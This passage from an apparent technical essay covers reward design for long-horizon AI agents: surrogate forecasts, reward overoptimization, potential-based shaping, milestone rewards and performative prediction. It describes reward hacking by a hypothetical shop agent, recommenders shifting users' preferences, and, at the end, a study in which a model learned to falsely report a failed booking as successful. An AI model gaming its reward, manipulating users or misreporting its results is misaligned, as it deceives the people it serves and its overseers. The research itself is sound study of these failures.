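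The theory also did not guarantee a match this close. A direct test found no clear violation of surrogacy with six quarters of data. It did reject comparability, though the difference between the locations was small. Without the surrogacy condition, the six-quarter data would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The researchers therefore suggest building a library of indices that have already matched long-run results in several studies.

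### Discounts that raise the forecast and lower the profit

Suppose half of the past shops were on busy streets, with average first-month sales of $25,000 and a following year's profit of $70,000. The other half were on quiet streets, with sales of $15,000 and a profit of $50,000. A predictor that sees only sales would learn

$$\text{predicted profit} = \$20{,}000 + 2 \times \text{first-month sales}$$

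The agent now tries a 20% discount at an average shop. Customers stock up, but they buy less at full price later, and some start waiting for the next sale. The figures below are invented averages.

| | No discount | 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
| First-month sales | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| First-month gross profit | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Predicted profit over the next year | $60,000 | $68,000 |
| Real profit over the next year | $60,000 | $54,000 |

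Discounts raise the forecast by $8,000 but lower the real profit by $6,000, so training on the forecast makes discounts more likely. Surrogacy fails here because two shops that each sold $22,000 in the first month get the same forecast of $64,000, even though the one that used discounts will earn less over the year.

Adding gross profit to the early measures would help distinguish busy shops, which have high sales and high gross profit, from discounting shops, which have only high sales. Athey and colleagues similarly suggest measuring the time people spend on the seller's website as well as clicks, because clickbait advertisements attract clicks without attracting buyers. The developer could also record the discount itself. But the predictor can learn the cost of discounts only if some of the past shops offered them, so this solution relies on comparability instead.

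Companies that run online experiments have seen such reversals. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The effects of pricing changes and of aggressive charging in games can also reverse.

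The workshop nevertheless judged reversals rare. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, found that an index based on 14 days of Netflix data led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days of data about 95% of the time. It still missed at least a fifth of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported.

That record is encouraging for a company comparing changes its staff designed, but it is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that raises the forecast. One workshop participant gave the example of a team whose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it can raise day-7 activity without creating the habit that made that activity a good predictor.

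### How Spotify rewards predicted listening

Recommender systems provide the best large-scale evidence that rewarding a forecast can work. Spotify used to choose podcast recommendations by the chance that a user would listen at all. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a system that also predicts how often the user will come back over about 60 days:

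$$\text{score} = P(\text{listen}) \times (1 + \text{predicted return days})$$

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on two days if they tried it. The same user has a 6% chance of trying a history show and would return to that one on nine days. The scores are 0.3 and 0.6, so the system recommends the history show even though the user is less likely to try it.

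The company predicts return days by fitting a model for each show to data from people who discovered it more than 60 days ago. This relies on a surrogacy assumption, that someone who finds a show through a recommendation will listen afterwards as much as a similar person who found it by searching. In one randomized test, the new score increased listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days.

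Maystre and colleagues chose to predict return visits to one show because total use of the app is too noisy. They compare measuring one recommendation's effect on total use to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. In offline experiments, their narrower model needed up to 120,000 times less data than a general one. A developer training an agent to run a shop might similarly predict what each supplier's products will earn instead of the whole shop's profit, although the products share cash and storage space.

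The original system could say little about new shows, since nobody had discovered them 60 days earlier. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, solved this by updating the forecast daily. Their model treats a show's average listening pattern as a list $\theta$ of 60 daily values and each listener's record $Y$ as a noisy copy of it:

$$\theta \sim N(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad Y \mid \theta \sim N(\theta, V)$$

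The company uses older shows to estimate the usual pattern $\mu$, the noise $V$ and the matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how listening on one day relates to listening on another across shows. After ten days it has seen only the first ten values, but it can use $\Sigma$ to revise its estimates of the other fifty. The predicted reward is the sum of all 60. Forecasts made at ten days were already fairly accurate.

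The company compared this with its earlier long-term system in a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. The table gives the change per recommendation shown.

| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| New shows that users started | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over the next 60 | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over the next 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

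These figures measure actual listening over 60 days, so they test the forecasts against the outcome. In simulations on the company's data, the choice of early measure mattered a lot. A system that rewarded only whether a listener returned the next day kept making poor choices, even after systems that waited for the real outcome had started improving.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar result. It used a surrogate index to decide which newspaper subscribers should get discounts. After the first month, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Policies trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice. A forecast built from several early measures can therefore estimate the effects of discounts that would mislead a forecast based on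 sales alone.

These systems have fewer chances to find a predictor's mistakes than a language-model agent does. Spotify's system chooses among existing podcasts and can't create one to suit its own forecast, and the company refits the models regularly. A purchasing agent, by contrast, can combine suppliers, prices and promotions in ways no shop has tried before.

### Why training makes the predictor less accurate

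Some disappointment is inevitable even if the predictor is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose rollouts differ in true profit with a standard deviation of $3,000, and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of $4,000. If both are normally distributed, the share of an above-average forecast that is real is

$$\frac{3{,}000^2}{3{,}000^2 + 4{,}000^2} = 0.36$$

A rollout with a forecast $5,000 above average therefore has an expected profit only $1,800 above average, because high forecasts are more likely to be overestimates. Under these assumptions, a higher forecast still always means a higher expected profit, so training would help less than the forecasts suggest but would do no harm.

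Training can do harm when it leads the policy into situations where the predictor is inaccurate, which can also happen with a critic. For example, if the agent offers more and more discounts, the predictor may consistently overestimate how well they work. Researchers call the result reward overoptimization, where the reward keeps rising while the real outcome gets worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model normally learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. To avoid paying for many human judgements, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized a policy against one of these, and scored the policy's responses with the large model.

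The true score first rose and then fell. The researchers related it to how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two policies' probabilities differ. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning was approximately

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its slope is zero, and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, it peaks at a distance of about 10 and has lost all its gains by 28.

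Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the true score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A shop developer may have far fewer than 2,000 shops with complete yearly records, although the two tasks are too different for that threshold to apply directly.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in newer methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one cause, a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This error may matter little while apologies are rare, but training makes them more common. The paper also found that the policy's internal activity differed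 clearly on overoptimized responses, which might help developers notice the problem before real outcomes arrive.

All of this can happen without the agent knowing that a predictor exists, though an agent that does know could also try to influence the predictor deliberately.

### Four remedies and their costs

**Refitting the predictor.** The developer adds new outcomes to the records and refits the predictor. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that alternate between updating the reward model and updating the policy. This suits chatbots, because people can rate new responses within days. But the shop would get its first correction for a new kind of discount a year after the rollout ended, and the policy might have changed thousands of times by then. Spotify's approach could shorten the delay, because three months of results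 already improve a forecast for the year.

Old rollouts are more useful for training the predictor than for updating the policy directly. The predictor only needs to learn which early measures lead to which outcomes, so it doesn't matter that an older policy placed the orders, as long as the new policy produces similar shops.

The developer can train an ensemble, a group of predictors that differ in some way, and lower the reward where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls this pessimism. Suppose three predictors forecast $68,000, $60,000 and $49,000 for a discounting shop, and $61,000, $60,000 and $59,000 for an ordinary one. The averages are close, at $59,000 and $60,000, but if the reward is the lowest forecast, the discounting shop's reward is $10,000 lower than the ordinary shop's.

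An ensemble takes more compute to train and run, although the survey describes versions that need less because their members share one language model and differ only in small added parts. These members also share the model's initial training. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles are more robust when their members' initial training differs too, but that even these members share some errors. For example, if no past shop offered discounts, all three predictors may forecast $68,000. Pessimism also discourages good new ideas.

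The developer can limit how far the policy moves by subtracting a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy. This keeps the agent closer to behaviour the predictor was trained on. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It made the true score level off sooner but did not raise the score the policy could reach at a given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty also reduces how much the agent improves, and *PIRA* (2025) says that such limits often leave some of a model's potential unused. Even a small change in the policy can be harmful, since an agent could start offering discounts while changing almost nothing else.

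**Following some cases to the end.** As with a critic, the developer can follow a random share of shops for the full year and compare their real profits with the forecasts. Large errors can be detected with few shops. If profits vary around the forecasts with a standard deviation of $15,000, the $14,000 error in the discount example would be at least twice its standard error with only five discounting shops. A $2,000 error would require 225. Both checks take a year. In the meantime, the developer must either pause training or keep using a predictor that may be wrong.

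Random selection matters because companies usually end experiments with very large effects early, as Sigerson and colleagues found, so their long-run records contain few extreme cases. A developer might instead follow the shops for which an ensemble's predictions differ most. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study of language reward models in which choosing new training examples that way worked no better than choosing them at random.

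## Can rewards for progress replace the final outcome?

A predicted-outcome reward scores a rollout once, when it ends. The developer of the household goods shop could also reward the agent during the month, whenever the shop seems to get closer to a profitable year. Developers commonly do this in one of three ways:

- A milestone reward pays a fixed amount for an event the developer chose in advance, such as having every product in stock.
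- A process reward model is a learned grader that scores each step. It might judge whether an order makes sense given the stock and the suppliers' prices.
- A progress reward is the change in the estimated chance of success. An order that raises the estimated chance of a profitable year from 50% to 58% earns 0.08.

Any of these gives the agent feedback long before the year ends, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most.

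### A bonus the agent can collect again and again

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

A shop agent could do something similar. Suppose the developer counts each dollar of profit as one point and adds 100 points whenever a sold-out product returns to the shelf. Each time the towels sell out, the shop loses $40 of profit. The last column of the table shows a different bonus, which also subtracts 100 points whenever a product sells out.

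| Event | Profit | Ordinary bonus | Bonus that is also taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towels sell out | −40 | 0 | −100 |
| Towels return to the shelf | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| Towels sell out again | −40 | 0 | −100 |
| Towels return again | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| Total, with profit included | −80 | +120 | −80 |

Each time the agent lets the towels run out and then restocks them, it gains 60 points with the ordinary bonus. With the other bonus it loses 40, the same as with no bonus.

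Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. The developer assigns every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the table, γ is 1 and the potential is 100 points for each product in stock. Over a whole rollout of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, as the predictions do in return decomposition, so the discounted bonuses add up to

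$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the task really ends at step $T$ and the final state has a potential of zero, the added rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, so this total is the same for every policy and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some environments.

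Milestones fit this rule. Klassen describes a grid on which an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. With $n$ flags collected and an estimated $t$ steps for the direct trip to the goal, one suitable potential is

$$\Phi = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

If $t$ is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The bonus works as a milestone reward, but if the agent could drop a flag, doing so would lose it those 8 points.

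Potential-based rewards lower both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantage stays the same. They can speed up learning by providing feedback earlier, but they do not change what an exact policy-gradient update would reinforce. The ideal potential is the value function, because the reward plus the bonus then equals the temporal-difference error from a perfect critic, and the agent gets credit for a good action immediately.

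### When the rollout stops before the goal

The shop is still open on day 30, so the last potential doesn't have to be zero. Suppose the shop sells 40 products, with 25 in stock on the first day and 38 on the last. At 100 points per product in stock, the bonuses add up to 3,800 − 2,500 = 1,300 points. The agent can't raise this total by emptying and refilling shelves, but it can earn the same 1,300 points by buying the cheapest version of 13 missing products on day 29.

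The developer has three options for that last potential, and none of them recovers the year's profit:

- Keeping it makes the shelves on day 30 part of the goal. If the potential is a forecast of the year's profit, the result is a predicted-outcome reward with the payments spread over the month.
- Setting it to zero restores the guarantee, but only for rewards the agent earned by day 30. The last step takes back everything the agent received for full shelves.
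- Adding a critic's estimate of what follows cancels the potential. A critic trained on the shaped rewards predicts $V - \Phi$, so the two terms add up to $V$, and the update depends on whether the critic is right about the rest of the year.

Shaping with a potential is therefore guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only for the rewards that training observes. If the outcome the owner cares about comes later, those rewards don't include it, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

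### Measuring progress by the chance of success

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) introduced progress rewards to the training of language models on mathematics. Earlier process reward models learned either from human labels for each step, which are expensive, or from automatic estimates of a step's value, made by completing the solution several times from that step and counting the correct answers. The automatic kind had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over rewarding the final answer.

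That automatic score mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. Suppose one step lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 55%, and another raises it from 20% to 40%. The first step gets the higher score, 0.55 against 0.40, although it did harm. Scoring each step by the change in that chance instead gives the first −0.05 and the second +0.20.

The estimate also has to come from a different policy, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. If the model measures progress by its own chance of success, it learns nothing new, because the policy gradient already uses that advantage. A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

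A simple prover makes several attempts with the original model and keeps a correct one if there is one. Suppose a step raises the model's chance of success from 5% to 10%. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 18.5% to 34.4%, so the step gets a reward of 0.16. With 100 attempts, it rises from 99.4% to almost 100%, so the reward is less than 0.01. Provers weaker than the model can also be useful, as long as they succeed more often after its good steps than after its bad ones.

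The training signal for each step adds the prover's progress, $A^{\mu}$, to the model's own expected result, $Q^{\pi}$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The constant α sets the weight given to progress. In tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the team trained a verifier to predict $A^{\mu}$. Reinforcement learning with this verifier improved accuracy by more than 6% over training on outcome rewards alone, and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

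This signal is close to potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because each step is credited only with its own change in the prover's chance of success, not with the later changes that would cancel it. This lets the signal alter the updates and encourage exploration, but it also means the outcome term has to stay.

The method also needs many completed attempts. The verifier learns from solutions that the prover finished from many intermediate points, and each solution is checked against a known answer. This is easy for a mathematics problem, but estimating the effect of one kettle order in the shop this way would require running many real or simulated shops for a year after the order.

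### Milestones for language agents

Web agents often repeat unproductive actions or commit to a poor intermediate goal, which *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes as an inability to find the next milestone. Outcome rewards also give failed attempts no credit for partial progress. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld's household tasks with GRPO, and 39–47% of attempts completed at least one milestone but then failed and earned zero reward.

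Their method, BEACON, detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as picking up an object or finishing heating it. It divides the rollout at these points. An action at step $t$ in a segment that ends with a milestone at step $t_k$ earns

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{\,t_k-t}$$

Here $R_{\text{ms}}$ is the milestone's reward and γ is 0.95, so an action ten steps before the milestone receives about 60% of that reward. BEACON compares each segment only with segments from other attempts that reached the same milestone. It adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage from the final outcome, so a good early action can get credit even if the attempt later fails.

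The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome (GRPO) | 72.8 | 56.8 | 21.1 |
| Final outcome, compared by state (GiGPO) | 86.1 | 65.0 | 25.8 |
| Milestones without the final outcome | 23.4 | 67.9 | not reported |
| Milestones and final outcome (BEACON) | 91.4 | 75.6 | 45.3 |

Each method was run with one random seed and tested on 128 tasks, so the 5-point lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld could be chance. The ScienceWorld gain is too large to be chance, but the environment there signals when the agent completes a subgoal, and BEACON uses this information while GRPO does not.

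The third row gives the most direct evidence on whether milestones can replace the final outcome. On WebShop, milestones alone worked better than the final outcome alone. On ALFWorld they worked very badly, which Wang and colleagues explain by saying that the model learned actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. The same kind of detector produced the milestones in both environments, and both sets looked reasonable in advance.

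Choosing the right milestones also matters. ALFWorld success was 74.2%, barely above GRPO, with boundaries at random points, but it was still 82.8% when half of the real milestones were hidden.

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds candidate milestones in successful rollouts and recurring traps in failed ones, rather than having people choose milestones by hand. It then weights each by how reliably it goes with the outcome. This would help the developer of a shop-running agent discover that full shelves don't reliably predict a good year, but only after enough shops had completed the year.

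### The case for rewarding only the outcome

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that agents can learn long interactive tasks without any of these aids. It claims that outcome-only training has looked weak because developers usually give the agent too few attempts at each task and let the policy drift as they train on the same tasks repeatedly.

The first problem is that the model learns nothing from a GRPO group whose attempts all succeed or all fail. With success rate $p$ and $n$ independent attempts, the probability of a mixed group is

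$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a task with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. The researchers therefore made 32 attempts at every task, including the hardest ones, which earlier teams had dropped as harmful. To limit drift, they made only one update from each batch, never reused old rollouts, and added a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

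Qwen3-14B was trained on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code. Each attempt averaged about 42 turns and earned a reward of 1 if the final state passed every test, and 0 otherwise. Training raised success on the standard test tasks from 22.8% to 79.5%. With more turns and a longer context at test time, one run reached 86.9%, the highest score on the public leaderboard in February 2026. A similar method raised Qwen3.5-9B's success on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, from 31.3% to 47.9%, though it included a small penalty for attempts that produced no testable repair.

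The researchers then retrained the AppWorld model with one setting changed at a time.

| Change | Effect on success (points) |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for leaving the original model | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | −5.4 |
| Reward for the fraction of tests passed | −1.8 |

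These results are good evidence that outcome-only training can go much further than its critics thought, but weaker evidence about why. Each variant had one training run, and the version with eight attempts also trained on a quarter as many rollouts. The researchers say the most important comparison they did not run is the one that would separate the two explanations. They treat the 1.8-point difference in the last row as only suggestive.

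That last row also doesn't test milestone rewards, because the fraction of tests passed is partial credit for the final state, calculated after the agent has finished. No variant rewarded the agent for reaching intermediate results. The study therefore shows that an agent can score highly on AppWorld without such rewards, but it doesn't show whether they would help.

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made successes common enough to learn from in another way. They chained school mathematics problems together, so that each answer fed into the next problem, and rewarded only the last answer. Training started with single problems and worked up to chains of five. This raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.8%, while training on five-problem chains alone brought no improvement. They conclude from a theoretical analysis that such a curriculum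 can provide a signal comparable to step-by-step rewards.

Both studies address outcomes that are rare but that a program checks as soon as the attempt ends. The AppWorld recipe would be very hard to use with late outcomes, because it made 90 updates, each using 2,880 results from fresh rollouts. For the shop, that would mean running 2,880 shops at once and waiting 395 days for each update, or 97 years in total. Reusing older rollouts would shorten the wait, but the recipe depends on using only fresh ones.

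A developer considering milestones should therefore ask why the agent learns so little from the final outcome. If the agent almost never succeeds, more attempts or easier starting tasks may be better than a substitute reward, but neither will make a result that takes a year arrive sooner.

### When milestones are safe substitutes

A milestone has to be hard to reach without real progress, not just common among shops that succeeded in the past. Suppose the milestone is to end the rollout with every product in stock. Before training rewards it, a quarter of rollouts reach it, all because the agent forecast demand well. Of those shops, 80% have a profitable year, compared with 20% of the others, for an overall rate of 35%. Once training rewards the milestone, the agent discovers that it can fill the shelves with the cheapest goods available, which leads to a profitable year only 10% of the time.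 If three-quarters of rollouts use this shortcut and the rest still forecast carefully, every rollout reaches the milestone, but only 27.5% of shops have a profitable year.

A better milestone would be repeat purchases at full price by customers from the first week. The agent would struggle to produce those without stocking products people liked, although three weeks is too short for a faulty kettle to deter anyone from buying again.

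The reward must also account for any dependence between milestones. BEACON assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly affects what follows. This is roughly true when the milestone is picking up a potato. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is less true when resources such as limited inventory carry over, or when time spent on one stage leaves less for the next.

In a shop, almost everything the agent does at one stage affects later stages. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for full shelves by day 20 and 50 for winning a contract to supply a café by day 30. It can earn all 100 by spending its cash on stock and then promising the café deliveries it can't afford to make. The wholesale simulation SMB Bench had the same problem when rewards for restocking onions didn't account for the trucks, storage and cash that other products needed.

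The developer can reduce this problem by including the shared resources in the milestone, for example by requiring full shelves and enough cash for the next month's orders. A potential that depends on both stock and cash can do the same. Both methods require the developer to know which dependencies matter, and it is easy to miss one. In the kettle order, for example, a milestone for having kettles in stock gives the same reward whichever supplier they came from.

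On ALFWorld, the final outcome reward corrected for milestones that misled the agent. An agent trained to run a shop on milestone rewards alone has no such correction for the first year. Its milestones might be as useful as WebShop's or as harmful as ALFWorld's, and the milestone rewards would look good in either case.

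## Does this training reward influencing the predictor or the outcome?

An agent that fills the shelves with cheap goods to earn a milestone reward has changed what the developer measures without improving the year ahead. Any substitute for the late outcome leaves room for this. Suppose the household goods shop's reward is a day-30 forecast of the year's profit, and the developer refits the predictor as more shops finish their year. The agent could raise its forecasts by influencing three different things:

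- The predictor's inputs are early measures such as sales and cash. The agent could persuade a café to pay in advance for a year's towels, which raises cash on day 30 but not the year's profit.
- The predictor itself depends on the records the developer fits it to. If the agent offered discounts only in shops on busy streets, which earn more anyway, the next version would learn to associate discounts with profit.
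- The shop's real future depends on whether the kettles last, among much else. Buying better kettles raises the forecast only if some of the benefit shows by day 30.

People influence predictors' inputs too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success at school.

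The table shows which kinds of influence each training method rewards.

| Method | Changing what the predictor or grader reads | Changing the predictor through refits | Changing the real late outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Only by falsifying records of the outcome | No predictor to change | Yes, until the last day the reward covers |
| Simulation | Yes, by exploiting errors in the simulator | Not normally | No, only the simulated outcome |
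| Bootstrapping | Yes, by stopping in a state the critic overvalues | Not normally | Only up to the cut-off |
| Predicted-outcome reward | Yes, by raising the early measures | Not normally | Only through effects visible in those measures |
| Milestones | Yes, by triggering a milestone without real progress | Not normally | Only through the milestones |

Refits are "not normally" a reason to act because they usually come after the developer has computed the rollout's reward. They change the rewards of later rollouts, but ordinary updates don't credit the earlier orders for those rewards. Refits can become a reason to act if a rollout is long enough to include one, or if the developer keeps whichever copy of the agent scores best over many rollouts.

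Training that waits for the real outcome rewards the agent for influencing that outcome, but this influence can still be harmful. An agent rewarded on a company's yearly profit could earn more reward by writing a returns policy so confusing that customers give up on returning broken kettles.

### When a forecaster can change the event

In the earlier example, a port had a 70% chance of reopening by Friday, and an honest 70% forecast had an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). That calculation assumed the forecaster couldn't affect the port. If the forecaster could guarantee the reopening by fixing a paperwork problem, it could forecast 100% and score 0. It could also score 0 by keeping the port closed and forecasting 0%.

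If the forecast equals the real probability $q$, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is $q(1-q)$. Moving the real probability from 70% to either 90% or 10% lowers the expected score from 0.21 to 0.09. The Brier reward therefore favours making the event more predictable, in either direction.

Training on live events could reinforce interference with the outcome. Suppose one of four GRPO rollouts gets a closed port reopened and forecasts a 100% chance of reopening, while the others forecast 70%. All four forecasts are about the same port, so the first gets a Brier score of 0 and the others get 0.09, where lower is better. The update then makes everything the first rollout did more likely, including the interference. Replays of past events avoid this problem because the rollouts can't change those outcomes.

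A forecast can also change an event just because people act on it. Perdomo and colleagues formalized this as performative prediction in 2020. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the idea's main tool, the distribution map $D(\theta)$, which gives the data that results when people use a predictor with parameters $\theta$. Retraining on that data changes the predictor, which changes the data again.

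For example, suppose a bank decides how much to lend the shop after reading a forecast $p$ of the shop's chance of surviving the year. More credit helps the shop survive, so its real chance is $q = 0.2 + 0.6p$.

| Forecast | Real chance of survival | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Only a forecast of 50% matches the survival rate that follows it, on average, and that forecast gets the worst score. If the developer repeatedly refits the predictor to the survival rate that followed its last forecast, a first forecast of 90% becomes 74%, then about 64%, and eventually settles at 50%. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes such a fixed point as performative stability. A training method that accounts for the forecast's effect on the bank would instead push the forecast to 0% or 100%. The same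 reward can therefore produce an honest or a distorted forecast, depending on how the developer computes the updates.

Even an honest forecast may be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which predictions match the real probabilities exactly but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylized example in which a government introduces social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%. Distancing prevents the cases, which are otherwise certain, so every forecast turns out wrong. The remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. The government's choice then doesn't affect whether each forecast is right.

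*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that the forecaster can still affect which action people choose under this remedy. Suppose the shop has a 70% chance of a good year with the usual kettles and 2% with the cheap ones. After honest forecasts, the owner buys the usual kettles and the expected score is 0.21. If the forecaster instead reports 0% for the usual kettles, the owner buys the cheap ones and the expected score improves to about 0.02. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the owner doesn't buy the usual kettles.

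### When does an incentive exist, and when can training act on it?

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to connect an agent's decision, the things the decision affects and the reward. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) gave rules for reading from such a diagram what an agent has an incentive to observe or control. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Everitt (2020) argued that these rules overstated the incentives that shape a policy. Under the revised rule for diagrams with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that thing to the reward.

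In the diagram for a predicted-outcome reward, one path leads from the kettle order through the first month's sales and the forecast to the reward. Another leads from the order through the broken kettles to the year's profit, but not to the reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the first month's sales but not the year's profit. If the developer waits for the outcome, the diagram has an arrow from the year's profit to the reward, and the agent gains an incentive to control profit. The diagram for the bank's forecast must include an arrow from the prediction to the outcome, as in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). The forecaster then has an incentive to control whether the shop survives.

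*Agent Incentives* (2021) stresses that the diagram must show real causes. For example, busy streets raise both first-month sales and yearly profit. A diagram with an arrow from sales to profit could fit past records just as well as one with arrows from the street to both. But only the first, incorrect diagram would suggest that an agent rewarded for profit should raise first-month sales by any means.

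Training may not find a behaviour that would raise the reward. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to act on it more often than chance, and pursued if the learner actually does. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. The incentive for the order that changes next year's predictor is hidden under ordinary updates, but selecting among copies of the agent may reveal it.

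Their 2020 experiments tested this in plain prediction as well as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. At each step a learner predicted two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction was zero for each. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero at the next step. Doing this raised the expected squared error by at least 0.25 at the current step and made the next step easier to predict. Learners almost never did this under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training with large populations.

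They then simulated a news recommender that tried to predict which article each user would click. Showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training with 20 recommenders reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. They built the articles' effects on users into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how strong those effects are on real platforms. It shows that changing the training procedure can bring out an incentive to influence users even when the reward stays the same.

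### Recommenders that change what users like

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning on engagement over time. Each simulated user's preferences could shift with the content shown. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly and were easier to satisfy, so the recommender trained on engagement over time could increase engagement by shifting users toward those preferences.

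The researchers scored the chosen content by the users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender to raise all three scores equally. The table gives totals averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Training | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
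|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement over time | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores over time | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training on engagement over time increased engagement by 31%, but the users got nothing from their choices by their original standards. The immediate-engagement recommender moved preferences in the same direction, though less far, so removing the incentive to change people doesn't remove the effect on them. The third recommender was trained on the measures used to score it, so its high scores are partly expected. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

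### Language models trained on user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. The model learned to influence both what users saw and what they did:

- When a flight-booking tool failed, users couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which earned a good rating before anyone found out.
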